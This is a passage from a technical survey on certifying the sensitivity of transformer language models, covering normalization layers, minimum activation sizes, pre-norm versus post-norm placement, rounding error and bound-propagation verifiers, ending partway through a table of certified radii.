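For the first normalization layer of a pre-norm language model, a computer can find ρ by enumeration. The layer receives token embeddings, which come from a finite table. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible sums, and a computer can quickly calculate the RMS size of each, or the standard deviation for LayerNorm. The smallest value is a proven lower bound ρ for every text. If an attacker can perturb the embeddings by an RMS distance of δ, the bound becomes ρ − δ. Enumeration is impractical after the first attention layer, because each vector then depends on other tokens in the sequence, and there are far too many sequences to check.

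A proof has to treat padding separately. PyTorch's embedding layer gives the designated padding token a zero vector by default, so the minimum norm over the table is zero unless the model adds position vectors. If attention masks the padding positions completely, their vectors don't affect any other token, and the proof can leave them out.

An image model has no finite vocabulary, but it usually computes each patch's embedding as a linear function of the pixels plus a bias and a position vector. Finding the embedding's smallest possible length over all pixel values between 0 and 1 is therefore a bounded least-squares problem, which is convex. Blank patches may have especially short embeddings. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, a patch of exactly that colour becomes zero, and only the bias and the position vector keep its embedding away from the origin.

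A constant built into the architecture gives a lower bound on ρ that holds at every layer. Suppose one coordinate always has the value a and no branch may write to it. It contributes a²/d to the mean square, so ρ is at least a/√d. For d = 768 and ρ = 0.1, a has to be 2.77. LayerNorm needs two such coordinates, a and −a, because centring would cancel a single one if all other coordinates also equalled a. The squares of their centred values sum to at least 2a², so a = 1.96 is enough. Adding these constants has the same effect as raising ε by a²/d (2a²/d for LayerNorm), so it changes what the network computes, and the network has to be trained with them. A bias can also provide a lower bound, as in the earlier example of stacked layers with a bias of RMS size 1.5.

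Checking the RMS size while the model runs adds little computation, since the layer computes that size anyway. The program compares each size with ρ and withholds the output, or raises an alarm, if one falls below it. For any two inputs that pass, the constant 1/√(ρ² + ε) applies at every layer. This holds even if inputs between the two fail the check, because the sector constraint applies to pairs. The check doesn't prove that the neighbours of a given input will pass, so an attacker may still be able to make the program withhold outputs.

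The smallest vector size observed over a data set gives a probabilistic bound for new inputs, but not a proof. If n texts and one new text come independently from the same source, the probability that the new text contains a smaller vector than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1), or about one in a million after a million texts. This bound does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses, and n is the number of texts rather than tokens because the tokens within one text are not independent.

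### Following one input through the layers

A local certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so its proof can use the activations at that nominal input and a bound on how far the activations at nearby inputs can be from them. If the nominal vector at some layer has RMS size r and the perturbed vector is within RMS distance δ of it, then the perturbed vector has RMS size at least r − δ. When δ < r, this bound can serve as ρ for that layer.

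Consider a chain of residual steps y = x + F(n(x)), where F has Lipschitz constant 1, the nominal vector has RMS size 1 at every layer, and ε is negligible. Both vectors have RMS size at least 1 − δ, so the gain of the normalization is at most 1/(1 − δ). Adding the skip path gives the update

δ → δ·(1 + 1/(1 − δ))

The two-point bound allows a slightly better one. The nominal denominator is exactly 1, so the gain is at most 2/(2 − δ).

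| Layers passed | Bound on the perturbation | Lower bound on the size | Perturbation with the better gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.827 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 1.004 | none | 0.769 |

After six layers, the perturbation bound exceeds the vector's nominal size, so the proof can no longer rule out a vector at the origin. The better gain delays this by one layer. After that, only ε and the cap of 2 limit changes in the output.

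Most of the growth in this example comes from the residual sum. With a normalization gain of exactly 1, the bound would still double at each layer and reach 0.64 after six layers and 1.28 after seven. The division speeds up the growth only in the last few steps. Over 24 steps, doubling alone would limit the initial perturbation to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

### How large activations are in trained models

In trained pre-norm models, residual stream vectors, which travel along the skip path, are on average far from the steep region and grow with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that their mean length in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, is 9.26 at the first layer and 941.86 at the last. With d = 2,048, these lengths correspond to RMS sizes of 0.20 and 21, at which a normalization layer has a gain of about 5 and 0.05, respectively. The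 paper numbers the last layer 31 although the model has 16 blocks, so it probably counts attention and feed-forward computations separately.

The growth rate differs between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (11 per cent per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (8 per cent) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (33 per cent). Among pre-norm models of equal width, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the deeper ones had a higher variance in the last layer.

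Geometry explains part of this. Adding a vector to a sum makes the sum longer unless the vector points sufficiently against it, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that branch outputs are correlated with the stream because each branch takes the stream as input. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) starts from independent contributions instead. A sum of L independent vectors of length 1 has a length of about √L, so the next layer's output must be about that long to have much influence. The paper suggests that the learned scale γ in the branch's input normalization may provide this length.

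If γ grows with the stream, as suspected, the growth of the denominator helps certificates much less. Suppose the nominal size in the example above grows at each layer, and the branch gain either stays at 1 or rises in proportion to the nominal size. The perturbation bound overtakes the nominal size after the following number of layers.

| Growth per layer | Branch gain fixed at 1 | Branch gain proportional to size |
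|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 6 |
| 11 per cent | 10 | 7 |
| 33 per cent | never | 10 |

A branch without a bias can't sustain exponential growth with a fixed gain. Its input has an RMS size below 1, so with a gain of 1 it adds less than 1 to the size of the stream, which is too little for 33 per cent growth once the stream exceeds about 3. The last column is therefore more realistic for models whose stream grows exponentially.

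The same conflict appears in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* by Sun, Song and colleagues (2025). They found that removing deep layers from pre-norm models hardly hurts performance and attributed this to the growing stream. In their 130-million-parameter pre-norm model, the average variance of layer outputs rose well above 100 within 10,000 training steps. Multiplying the normalization output in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ kept it around 25. They prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, assuming that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

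Sun and colleagues then bound the network's Jacobian by the product over layers of

1 + A/σ + B/σ²

where σ² is the variance at that layer and A and B are constants. If σ² grows exponentially, the product stays below a fixed limit at any depth. But if A and B are fixed, the branch gains are limited too, and by the argument above each branch without a bias adds at most a fixed amount to the size of the stream. Then σ grows at most linearly and σ² at most quadratically, so the exponential case needs branch gains that grow with depth.

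Linear growth of σ with depth would make the product much smaller. With A = 1, B = 0 and σ = ℓ at layer ℓ, the product over 24 layers is 25, compared with about 17 million when σ = 1 throughout. These figures describe infinitesimal changes around inputs of the stated size, so they depend on the lower bound that a certificate has to prove.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves upper bounds on activation size in trained networks. With weight decay, the mean absolute value of the activations in a pre-norm network grows at most exponentially with depth, or at most linearly if the network also normalizes each branch's output. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prevent an activation vector from being close to the origin.

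### Averages and minima

All the measurements above are averages over tokens, but a certificate depends on the smallest vector. A few very large vectors can also raise the average. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 30 and one has length 3,000, the mean is about 60, twice the typical length. Such large vectors can come from massive activations, which are single coordinates far larger than the others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that pre-norm networks tolerate them because of scale cancellation.

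Some evidence suggests that activation vectors vary little in length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested seven models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 70B, on 40 prompts each, and all seven passed its test for lengths concentrated around their average. But the reported values are averaged over layers, and 40 prompts are too few to find rare small vectors. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* notes that a layer's output can match the size of the residual stream only on average, so it is too large for tokens with unusually small vectors and too small for tokens with unusually large ones.

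A vector at the first layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B would have to be about 65 times smaller than the average there to reach √ε = 0.0032, and a vector at the last layer about 6,500 times smaller. Ordinary text is therefore unlikely to produce activations in the steep region, but a certificate must also cover inputs that someone has deliberately searched for.

Small branch outputs need separate treatment if the architecture normalizes them before adding them to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in several current models, layers in the second half contribute much less relative to the stream than those in the first half. These contributions can still be far from zero. If the stream has RMS size 21, a branch output 5 per cent as large has RMS size 1, which is 330 times √ε. A branch output can be exactly zero at the start of training, as in the new blocks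 that Cheng and colleagues insert, whose final weight matrix is zero. This causes no trouble in their layers, which normalize the sum, but a normalization applied to the branch output alone would start at its steepest point.

### Rounding errors

Half precision rounds the squares of coordinates smaller than about 0.00017 in magnitude to zero, so a vector made up of such coordinates has a computed mean square of zero. This hardly matters with ε = 10⁻⁵, but half precision can also round a tiny ε to zero, and the layer then divides a non-zero vector by zero. Large activations can also cause problems. The square of 256 exceeds the largest half-precision number, so one massive activation can make the denominator infinite and the output zero. Computing the normalization in single precision avoids both problems at these sizes.

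LayerNorm is more vulnerable to rounding error than RMSNorm because it subtracts the mean first. Half-precision numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.0625 apart. Half precision therefore rounds all four coordinates of (100.001, 100, 100, 99.999) to 100, and LayerNorm returns zeros instead of about (0.31, 0, 0, −0.31). Single precision preserves the differences between the coordinates to within about 0.4 per cent.

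Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, analyse both layers without ε. Their error bound for LayerNorm grows without limit as a coordinate approaches the mean, while RMSNorm appears more stable. They measure error relative to each output coordinate, so a single coordinate near the mean is enough to make the relative error large, even if the absolute error is negligible. The absolute error becomes large when all coordinates are close to the mean, as in the example above. In their simulations of 5,000 randomly initialized transformers with up to 40 layers, the mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower. Large errors were therefore rare, so the worst-case bound describes few of the networks.

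Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, includes ε. To first order, the rounding error of LayerNorm before the bias is at most a constant times

(machine precision) · γ_max · ‖x‖ · (ε + 2σ²)/(σ² + ε)^(3/2)

where σ² is the variance of the coordinates and machine precision is the largest relative error of one rounding. The last factor equals 1/s + σ²/s³, the same sum of two Jacobian terms that Cheng and colleagues bound, so it is between one and two times the true gain 1/s. Rounding thus acts like a small relative error in the input, which the layer then amplifies. For the vector above, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.004 in single precision and 32 in half precision, although no output before scaling is longer than 2.

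The factor decreases as ε increases, so Baek built a controller that raises ε while the model runs, at layers where the predicted error is large and comes mainly from LayerNorm. On GPT-2, the worst relative deviation from a single-precision reference was 0.0031 with the controller, compared with 0.0085 from raising ε at the same number of randomly chosen layers.

Such a controller complicates a certificate because, if it chooses ε from the current activations, two nearly identical inputs can receive different values of ε. Their outputs then differ even where the inputs agree, so the incremental sector constraint no longer holds. A proof would have to fix the chosen values of ε for all inputs it covers or bound the effect of switching between them.

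## Does it matter whether normalization comes before or after the residual sum?

Yes, and the better placement for a certificate depends on whether the proof includes a minimum activation size. Over all inputs, pre-norm gives the smaller bound on sensitivity, by a factor of thousands if the residual branches are weak. If the proof also establishes a minimum activation size, post-norm soon gives the smaller bound, because each normalization returns the vector on the skip path to an RMS size near 1.

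### Bounds without a minimum activation size

Emadi derives a bound for a full layer under each placement, measuring a change by the largest RMS size among its tokens. L_LN is LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant, which is at most max|γ|/√ε, and L_att and L_ff are the Lipschitz constants of the attention and feed-forward branches.

In a pre-norm attention step, y = x + A(LN(x)), a change in x reaches y through the skip path, which leaves it unchanged, and through the branch, which multiplies its size by at most L_LN·L_att. The step's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 + L_LN·L_att.

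In a post-norm step, y = LN(x + A(x)), the sum comes first and changes by at most 1 + L_att times the change in x. The normalization then multiplies everything by up to L_LN, including the part that came along the skip path. The feed-forward step works the same way in each case, so a full layer has the bounds

pre-norm: (1 + L_LN·L_att)·(1 + L_LN·L_ff)

post-norm: L_LN²·(1 + L_att)·(1 + L_ff)

The pre-norm bound holds for every input because LayerNorm limits the RMS size of attention's input to max|γ| + max|β|. The post-norm bound requires input tokens within the same limit, which every layer after the first satisfies. The first layer's input is raw embeddings, so it needs a separate limit. The feed-forward network needs no input limit, because with ReLU its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its two matrix norms everywhere. Emadi lists RMSNorm as an open extension, but these steps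 use only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the output, and RMSNorm has both.

The same difference in input sets appears in *Measure Neural Mappings*, which treats tokens as random samples from a probability distribution and proves that a transformer's output converges as the number of samples grows. With pre-norm, the distribution only needs finite moments. With post-norm, the first block requires a distribution with thin tails, and later blocks act on tokens confined to a fixed ball.

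The next table uses γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, so that L_LN is 316, and gives both branches the same constant.

| Constant of each branch | Pre-norm layer | Post-norm layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,600 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,060 | 121,000 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 102,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 |

Small branch constants can keep the pre-norm bound close to 1, but not the post-norm bound, because pre-norm divides only inside the branch while post-norm also divides on the skip path. The constants must be well below √ε, so a smaller ε requires smaller constants. With ε = 10⁻¹² and branch constants of 0.01, the pre-norm layer has a bound of 100 million.

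Some networks attain both bounds. The zero token belongs to both input sets, and if each branch multiplies its input by a positive constant and has no bias, that token stays zero, so every normalization operates at its steepest point.

### How small an attention branch can be

A branch constant of 0.01 is hard to prove for attention. For heads of width d_h and inputs of RMS size at most B, Emadi's bound is

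L_att = ‖W_O‖ · Σ ( ‖V‖ + (2dB²/√d_h)·‖Q‖·‖K‖·‖V‖ )

where the sum runs over the heads, Q, K and V are a head's query, key and value matrices, W_O is the output matrix, and ‖·‖ is the matrix norm. The first term covers changed tokens averaged with the old attention weights. Averaging can't lengthen the longest vector, so this term contains only the value matrix. The second term covers changed weights applied to the old tokens.

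With twelve heads of width 64, d = 768, B = 1 and all matrix norms equal to 1, L_att is 12 × (1 + 192) = 2,316. The attention step of a pre-norm layer then has a bound of about 732,000. To reduce L_att to 0.01, all the matrix norms would have to be about 0.027.

For small changes around one known input, Emadi multiplies the second term by a factor θ, computed from the attention weights p at that input:

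θ = 4·max p(S)·(1 − p(S))

Here S ranges over sets of tokens, and p(S) is the total weight on S. The factor θ is 1 if some set has exactly half of the weight, and 0 if one token has all of it. A token with weight 0.9 gives θ = 0.36. The weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) are uneven, but θ is 1 because the first two tokens have half of the weight.

Emadi measured a lower bound on θ while training pre-norm models with 774 million parameters. Attention became much more concentrated, with the largest weight in a row rising from 0.010 to 0.174 on average, but the median lower bound on θ stayed at or above 0.995 at every sampled layer and checkpoint. The Lipschitz bound uses the largest θ over all positions of a head, so this refinement barely tightened the bound for at least one head in each sampled layer.

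### The identity term

The Jacobians of the two placements differ in the same way as the bounds. With J_A and J_LN as the Jacobians of attention and LayerNorm, one attention step has the Jacobian

pre-norm: I + J_A·J_LN

post-norm: J_LN·(I + J_A)

If J₁ and J₂ are the products J_A·J_LN in two consecutive pre-norm steps, multiplying the step Jacobians gives I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. The identity term I describes a change that travels along the skip path without being divided by LayerNorm. The expanded post-norm product has no such term, because each of its terms contains a LayerNorm Jacobian from every step.

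If all residual branches output zero, the blocks of a twelve-layer pre-norm network form the identity map. The post-norm network becomes 24 normalization layers in a row, with a combined gain of 10⁶⁰ at the origin, although the stack behaves like a single normalization away from the origin. Emadi does not rank the placements by these bounds and warns that they don't establish how sensitive either kind of layer actually is.

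### Bounds with a minimum activation size

The vector that enters a post-norm step is the output of an earlier normalization. For RMSNorm with γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, an input of RMS size 0.1 gives an output of RMS size 0.9995, and an input of RMS size 0.01 gives 0.95. A weak lower bound on the size of one normalization's input therefore gives a much stronger lower bound on the size of the vector entering the next step.

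Suppose the branch output has RMS size at most b, with b below 1. The sum of the skip path and the branch then has RMS size at least about 1 − b, so the gain of the normalization is at most 1/(1 − b). The normalized output again has RMS size near 1, so the same argument applies to the next step. If the branch has Lipschitz constant a, the whole step has Lipschitz constant at most (1 + a)/(1 − b).

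The size b can be easier to bound than a. Attention applies W_O to weighted averages of value vectors, so the size of its output is at most ‖W_O‖ times the sum of the norms of the value matrices, times the size of the largest token. This bound doesn't depend on the query and key matrices, which dominate the Lipschitz constant.

In a pre-norm network, nothing rescales the state, which is the vector on the skip path. If the state starts with an RMS size of 1 and each branch adds a vector of RMS size at most 0.1, the lower bound on the state's RMS size is 0.9 after one branch, 0.8 after two, and zero after ten. When the state has RMS size r, a branch with constant 0.1 has a gain of at most 0.1/r, so the step has a constant of at most 1 + 0.1/r. The next table gives the product of these constants for a = b = 0.1. Attention and feed-forward computations count as separate branches.

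| Branches passed | Smallest possible pre-norm state | Pre-norm bound | Pre-norm bound after a final normalization | Post-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.67 | 2.73 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 55 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 3,480 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 11,700 | 3.7 million | 11 |
| 24 | 0 | 1.7 × 10²² | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 123 |

The fourth column includes the pre-norm network's final normalization, which also divides the skip path, so weak branches don't reduce its gain. With all branches at zero and no lower bound on the state, the pre-norm network still has a constant of 316. With the final layer included, post-norm has the smaller bound from the second branch onwards. A certificate that only needs to show that the answer stays the same can avoid the factor from the final normalization if that layer is an RMSNorm and the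 output map has no bias, because the layer then can't change which answer scores highest.

A pre-norm network's gain can come within a factor of about eleven of the large bound. Suppose the first ten branches multiply their normalized input by −0.1 and the other fourteen by +0.1. Each of the first ten shortens the state by almost exactly 0.1, so in every direction there is a starting size very close to 1 for which the state reaches the origin after those ten. Each remaining branch then multiplies a small change by 32.6, for a total gain of about 1.5 × 10²¹. Trained networks are unlikely to do this, since their states usually grow with depth, but a proof of a much smaller bound has to use the actual weights to rule it out.

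A simple network attains the post-norm bound. Suppose that, in two dimensions, every branch multiplies the first coordinate by −0.1 and the second by +0.1. Each sum shrinks the vector (1.41, 0) to 0.9 times its length, and the normalization restores it. A small change in the second coordinate grows by a factor of 1.1/0.9 at each step, or about 123 over 24 steps.

These advantages hold only when the branches are weak. With a = b = 0.5, a post-norm step has a constant of 3, which compounds to 2.8 × 10¹¹ over 24 steps. If b is 1 or more, the branch can cancel the skip path completely, and only ε limits the gain.

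### How LayerNorm's learned parameters can undo the lower bound

The post-norm argument has to be modified for LayerNorm, because the learned bias β can produce a vector of ordinary size that the next layer's centring maps to the origin.

In four dimensions with γ = 1 and β = (2, 2, 0, 0), LayerNorm normalizes the input (−5, −5, 5, 5) to (−1, −1, 1, 1), and adding β gives (1, 1, 1, 1). This vector has an RMS size of 1, but it is zero after centring. If the next branch adds nothing, the next LayerNorm has a gain of 316 at this point, and the two layers together amplify a small change about 63 times. With β = 0, they would shrink it to a fifth of its size.

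The learned scale can have the same effect if its entries differ in sign. With γ = (1, −1), LayerNorm turns the normalized vector (1, −1) into (1, 1).

A condition on the parameters excludes both cases. Let v be the normalized vector, whose coordinates sum to zero, and suppose every entry of γ is at least γ_min > 0. The dot product of v with γ ⊙ v is at least γ_min·‖v‖². Centring γ ⊙ v does not change this dot product, because v is already centred. The centred version of γ ⊙ v therefore has at least γ_min times the length of v. Let β_c be the RMS size of β after centring. After the branch adds its output, the centred sum has an RMS size of at least about

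γ_min − β_c − b

For γ_min = 0.9, β_c = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.6, so the next normalization has a gain of at most 1.7. In the failing example, γ_min and β_c are both 1, so the lower bound is zero even before the branch adds anything. RMSNorm usually has no bias and doesn't centre, so its lower bound is just min|γ| − b.

Pre-norm networks avoid this problem because the output of one LayerNorm never feeds directly into the next along the skip path. Their lower bound still has to apply to the centred state, and a branch can push the state towards a constant vector, which centring maps to zero.

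### Normalizing the output of a branch

A third placement normalizes a branch at both ends:

y = x + LN_out(f(LN_in(x)))

Here f is the attention or feed-forward computation. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* calls this Peri-LN and lists Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it. Designers adopted it to make training more stable and keep activations from growing too large.

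For certificates, the output normalization adds another source of amplification. A change in the branch passes through two divisions, so the step's Lipschitz constant over all inputs is at most 1 + L_LN²·L_f, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f. A variant that normalizes only the branch output, y = x + LN_out(f(x)), has one division per branch, but attention then receives an unnormalized state.

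| Placement | Bound for one step | Full layer, branch constants 1 | Full layer, branch constants 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1 + L_LN·L_f | 100,600 | 17 |
| Post-norm | L_LN·(1 + L_f) | 400,000 | 102,000 |
| Peri-LN | 1 + L_LN²·L_f | 10¹⁰ | 1,002,000 |
| Output only | 1 + L_LN·L_f | 100,600 | 17 |

The last row is misleading for attention, whose constant grows with the square of its input size. With γ = 1 and β = 0, each branch adds at most 1 to the RMS size of the state, so the 24th branch may receive tokens of RMS size 24 if the state started at 1. The second term of Emadi's attention bound is then 576 times as large as at size 1.

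The output normalization is applied to the branch output alone, with no skip path adding a vector of known size to it, so a lower bound on the state doesn't keep the normalization's input away from zero. The branch f can return zero even for ordinary inputs. For example, attention that weights two opposite tokens equally returns their average, which is zero.

For example, let f be a feed-forward layer that keeps the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and sets the second to zero. The state (0, 1.41) has an RMS size of 1, and f returns zero for it. If the first coordinate changes from 0 to 0.01, f returns (0.01, 0), and an output RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ enlarges this to (1.29, 0). The new state is (1.30, 1.41). A pre-norm step without the output normalization would give (0.02, 1.41).

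Weak branches help less in Peri-LN than in pre-norm, because the output normalization cancels the scale of f. Dividing the weights of f by 100 leaves the branch output almost unchanged unless it was already close to zero. A Peri-LN branch therefore has an RMS size near 1 for most inputs, whatever its weights, and the lower bound on the size of a state that starts at RMS size 1 can fall to zero at the first branch.

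*Stability of Transformers* proposes multiplying each branch by a constant such as 0.1 before adding it. With γ = 1 and β = 0, this limits the change in the state to 0.1 per branch without any assumption about the weights of f. Training can undo part of this by enlarging γ, so a proof has to use the trained values. The proof also needs a minimum size for the output of f, such as from a large enough bias in the branch or a check while the model runs.

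### Stable training and certified sensitivity

Training stability, meaning whether optimization avoids diverging or stalling, depends on the gradients that occur during training, while a certificate depends on the largest gain over every input in a set. A placement that helps one can therefore hurt the other. Designers changed the placement to improve training, first from post-norm to pre-norm, which trains without a warmup, and then, in some models, to Peri-LN.

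*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* compares pre-norm with Peri-LN by treating training as a control problem, in which the branch outputs steer the state towards a low loss. It leaves out post-norm and omits ε from its formulas. Without weight decay, the pre-norm training problem has solutions with arbitrarily large branch outputs, because the loss depends only on the final state and nothing penalizes the size of the outputs.

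With weight decay, the paper's exponential bound on pre-norm activations is proportional to (1 + C)^D, where D is the number of blocks and C depends on the strength of the decay. The proof divides by the length of the shortest token at every layer, so C is finite only if all tokens stay away from the origin, which the theorem does not state as an assumption. The division is also unnecessary because, as shown earlier, a branch with bounded weights and no bias adds at most a fixed amount to the state. Activations in such pre-norm networks therefore grow at most linearly with depth, as they do with Peri-LN.

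Another theorem bounds the distance between the outputs of a Peri-LN network for two input distributions by a multiple of the distance between the inputs, plus a term proportional to 4·D·γ_max. The extra term comes from bounding the difference between two branch outputs by twice their maximum size, so it remains even when the inputs are almost identical. For D = 12 and γ_max = 1, it allows a difference of RMS size 48, so the theorem bounds the difference in outputs but doesn't guarantee that a small change in the input has a small effect.

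In the backward results, the Jacobian of each branch grows in proportion to the branch's activations in pre-norm but doesn't depend on their magnitude in Peri-LN. The scale cancels in Peri-LN because multiplying the output of f by c multiplies the Jacobian of f by c and the Jacobian of the output normalization by 1/c. This protects training from exploding gradients when activations become large. The Jacobian still varies between inputs, because the output normalization is steep where f returns a nearly zero vector, as in the example above.

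In the paper's experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model trained for 20,000 steps, five times per setting.

| Placement | Diverged with weight decay | Diverged without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Peri-LN | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| No normalization | 5 of 5 | not reported |

One failure against none could easily be chance. Pooling both settings gives four failures in ten pre-norm runs and none in ten runs with the other placement. If placement made no difference, all four failures would be pre-norm about 4 per cent of the time. In longer runs, placement mattered less for larger models. At 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the validation losses of the two placements differed by about 0.01. Multiplying the branches by 0.1 gave Peri-LN the lowest loss at all three sizes, but the loss was at most 0.02 lower than without the scaling.

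Emadi compared pre-norm with post-norm in models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, using three random seeds for each placement.

| | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Final training loss by seed | 4.50, 4.51, 4.51 | 4.98, and about 7.67 twice |
| Gradient spikes per run | 9 | 35 |
| Largest gradient norm before clipping | 35 | 112 |

Two of the post-norm runs stopped improving after about 250 updates. In those runs, the gradients of layers 0 to 33 were at most 0.000007, while the last layer's was 0.04. The runs cover only the first 2,000 updates, or 131 million tokens, at one model size, and Emadi makes no claim about fully trained models. The paper describes one learning-rate schedule, so the runs don't show how post-norm would perform with a schedule tuned for it. Emadi also states that the runs don't identify the cause of the gap.

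The missing identity term is a possible cause. Emadi's expansion of the post-norm Jacobian has one term that contains only LayerNorm Jacobians. This term shrinks geometrically with depth if max|γ| is smaller than every token's standard deviation by a fixed proportion at every layer. Suppose γ = 1 and each branch output has RMS size 1 and is unrelated to the state. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so each step multiplies the term by at most 0.71, and after 72 steps it is at most about 10⁻¹¹. The other terms, which pass through the branches, may be much larger.

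The identity term does not guarantee large gradients in pre-norm networks either, because the other terms can cancel it. In Emadi's example, the steps alternately multiply a number by 1 + a and 1 − a. With a = 0.5, the Jacobian after 24 steps is about 0.03.

Small gradients in the early layers can also mean that the output hardly responds to the input, which makes a network easy to certify but hard to train. The gradients in these runs don't show whether this happened, because they are derivatives with respect to weights on training data, not gains from activations to outputs. Testing Emadi's shrinking condition would require max|γ| divided by each token's standard deviation at every layer, which the runs did not record. This ratio is also an upper bound on the layer's local gain at that token.

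## How have verifiers and model designers dealt with the division?

Verifiers have bounded the division one arithmetic step at a time, removed it from the networks they certify, or started the proof from a point after it. Designers who want a small Lipschitz constant have mostly kept the centring and dropped the division. Without the division, the layer's output is no longer bounded, so they usually have to change attention as well.

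### How bound propagation loses the denominator

Bound propagation works forwards from the input. For every number inside the network, it computes a range that contains the number for all inputs in a given set. The simplest version propagates intervals. Linear bound propagation, whose best-known form is CROWN, instead propagates linear functions of earlier numbers, so it tracks which numbers move together.

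These methods have rules for simple operations, so a verifier splits LayerNorm into steps. It centres the vector, squares each coordinate, averages the squares and adds ε, takes the square root, takes the reciprocal, and multiplies the result by each centred coordinate.

The earlier example x = (9, 3, 3, 1) has the centred vector (5, −1, −1, −3). If each centred coordinate varies by up to δ and ε = 10⁻⁵, interval arithmetic gives these bounds for the first output.

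| δ | Lower bound on the denominator | Upper bound on the first output | Largest actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.12 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.68 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.73 |
| 4.9 | 0.050 | 198 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 3,162 | 1.73 |

At δ = 3, the second coordinate lies between −4 and 2. Its square can be zero, so it adds nothing to the lower bound on the denominator. At δ = 5, all four ranges include zero, so only ε remains in that lower bound. The bound at δ = 3 also uses inconsistent values for the first coordinate, 8 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator.

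Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived linear bounds for each of these steps. Squaring is convex, so any tangent is a valid lower bound. They require the tangent to stay non-negative over the range, because the next step takes a root. For a range that doesn't include zero, they choose the tangent at the midpoint or at twice the endpoint nearer zero, whichever is closer to zero. (For positive ranges the appendix prints the larger of the two, but its own condition requires the smaller.) For a range that includes zero, the only tangent that qualifies is the horizontal line at zero.

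The loss depends on the shape of the input set. Suppose the layer receives 768 coordinates whose centred values are approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so the largest has a magnitude of about 3.2. An attacker may add any vector of Euclidean length up to r. Any single coordinate can then change by almost r, but they cannot all change that much at once.

| r | Denominator bound from intervals | Denominator bound from linear functions | True minimum |
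|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.86 |

Linear bounds do better because they account for all coordinates sharing a single change of length r. They lose this advantage once every range includes zero. The true denominator hardly moves, since a change of length 4 has an RMS size of only 0.14.

The explosion therefore comes from looseness in the proof. The two-point bound 2/(s(x) + s(y)), applied to the whole layer at once, limits the length of the output change to about 4.3 for r = 4. But that bound gives only a ball of possible outputs, without linking each output change to the input change that produces it, so a verifier that uses it can no longer cancel the change in the branch against the change on the skip path.

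Softmax also divides by a quantity that depends on the input, but the problem is easier to solve there because the denominator is a sum of exponentials, which are always positive. For an exponent between l and u, the exponential's tangent at d is positive over the whole range if d is below l + 1, so Shi and colleagues choose d below that value.

### Certified radii with and without the division

Shi and colleagues then removed the division from LayerNorm, leaving γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) + β. They trained small sentiment classifiers from scratch with standard LayerNorm, with this centring-only layer, and with no normalization. For each classifier, they computed the largest ball around one word's embedding within which the predicted sentiment provably stays the same. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the prediction when substituted. The next table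 gives averages for Euclidean distance. Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and SST contains sentences from film reviews.

| Data and depth | Normalization | Accuracy (%) | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer | Radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | standard | 91.7 | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| | centring only | 91.5 | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
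| | none | 91.4 | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | standard | 92.0 | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| | centring only | 91.5 | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| | none | 91.5 | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | standard | 83.0 | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
| | centring only | 83.2 | 0.454 | 0.7 | 69% |
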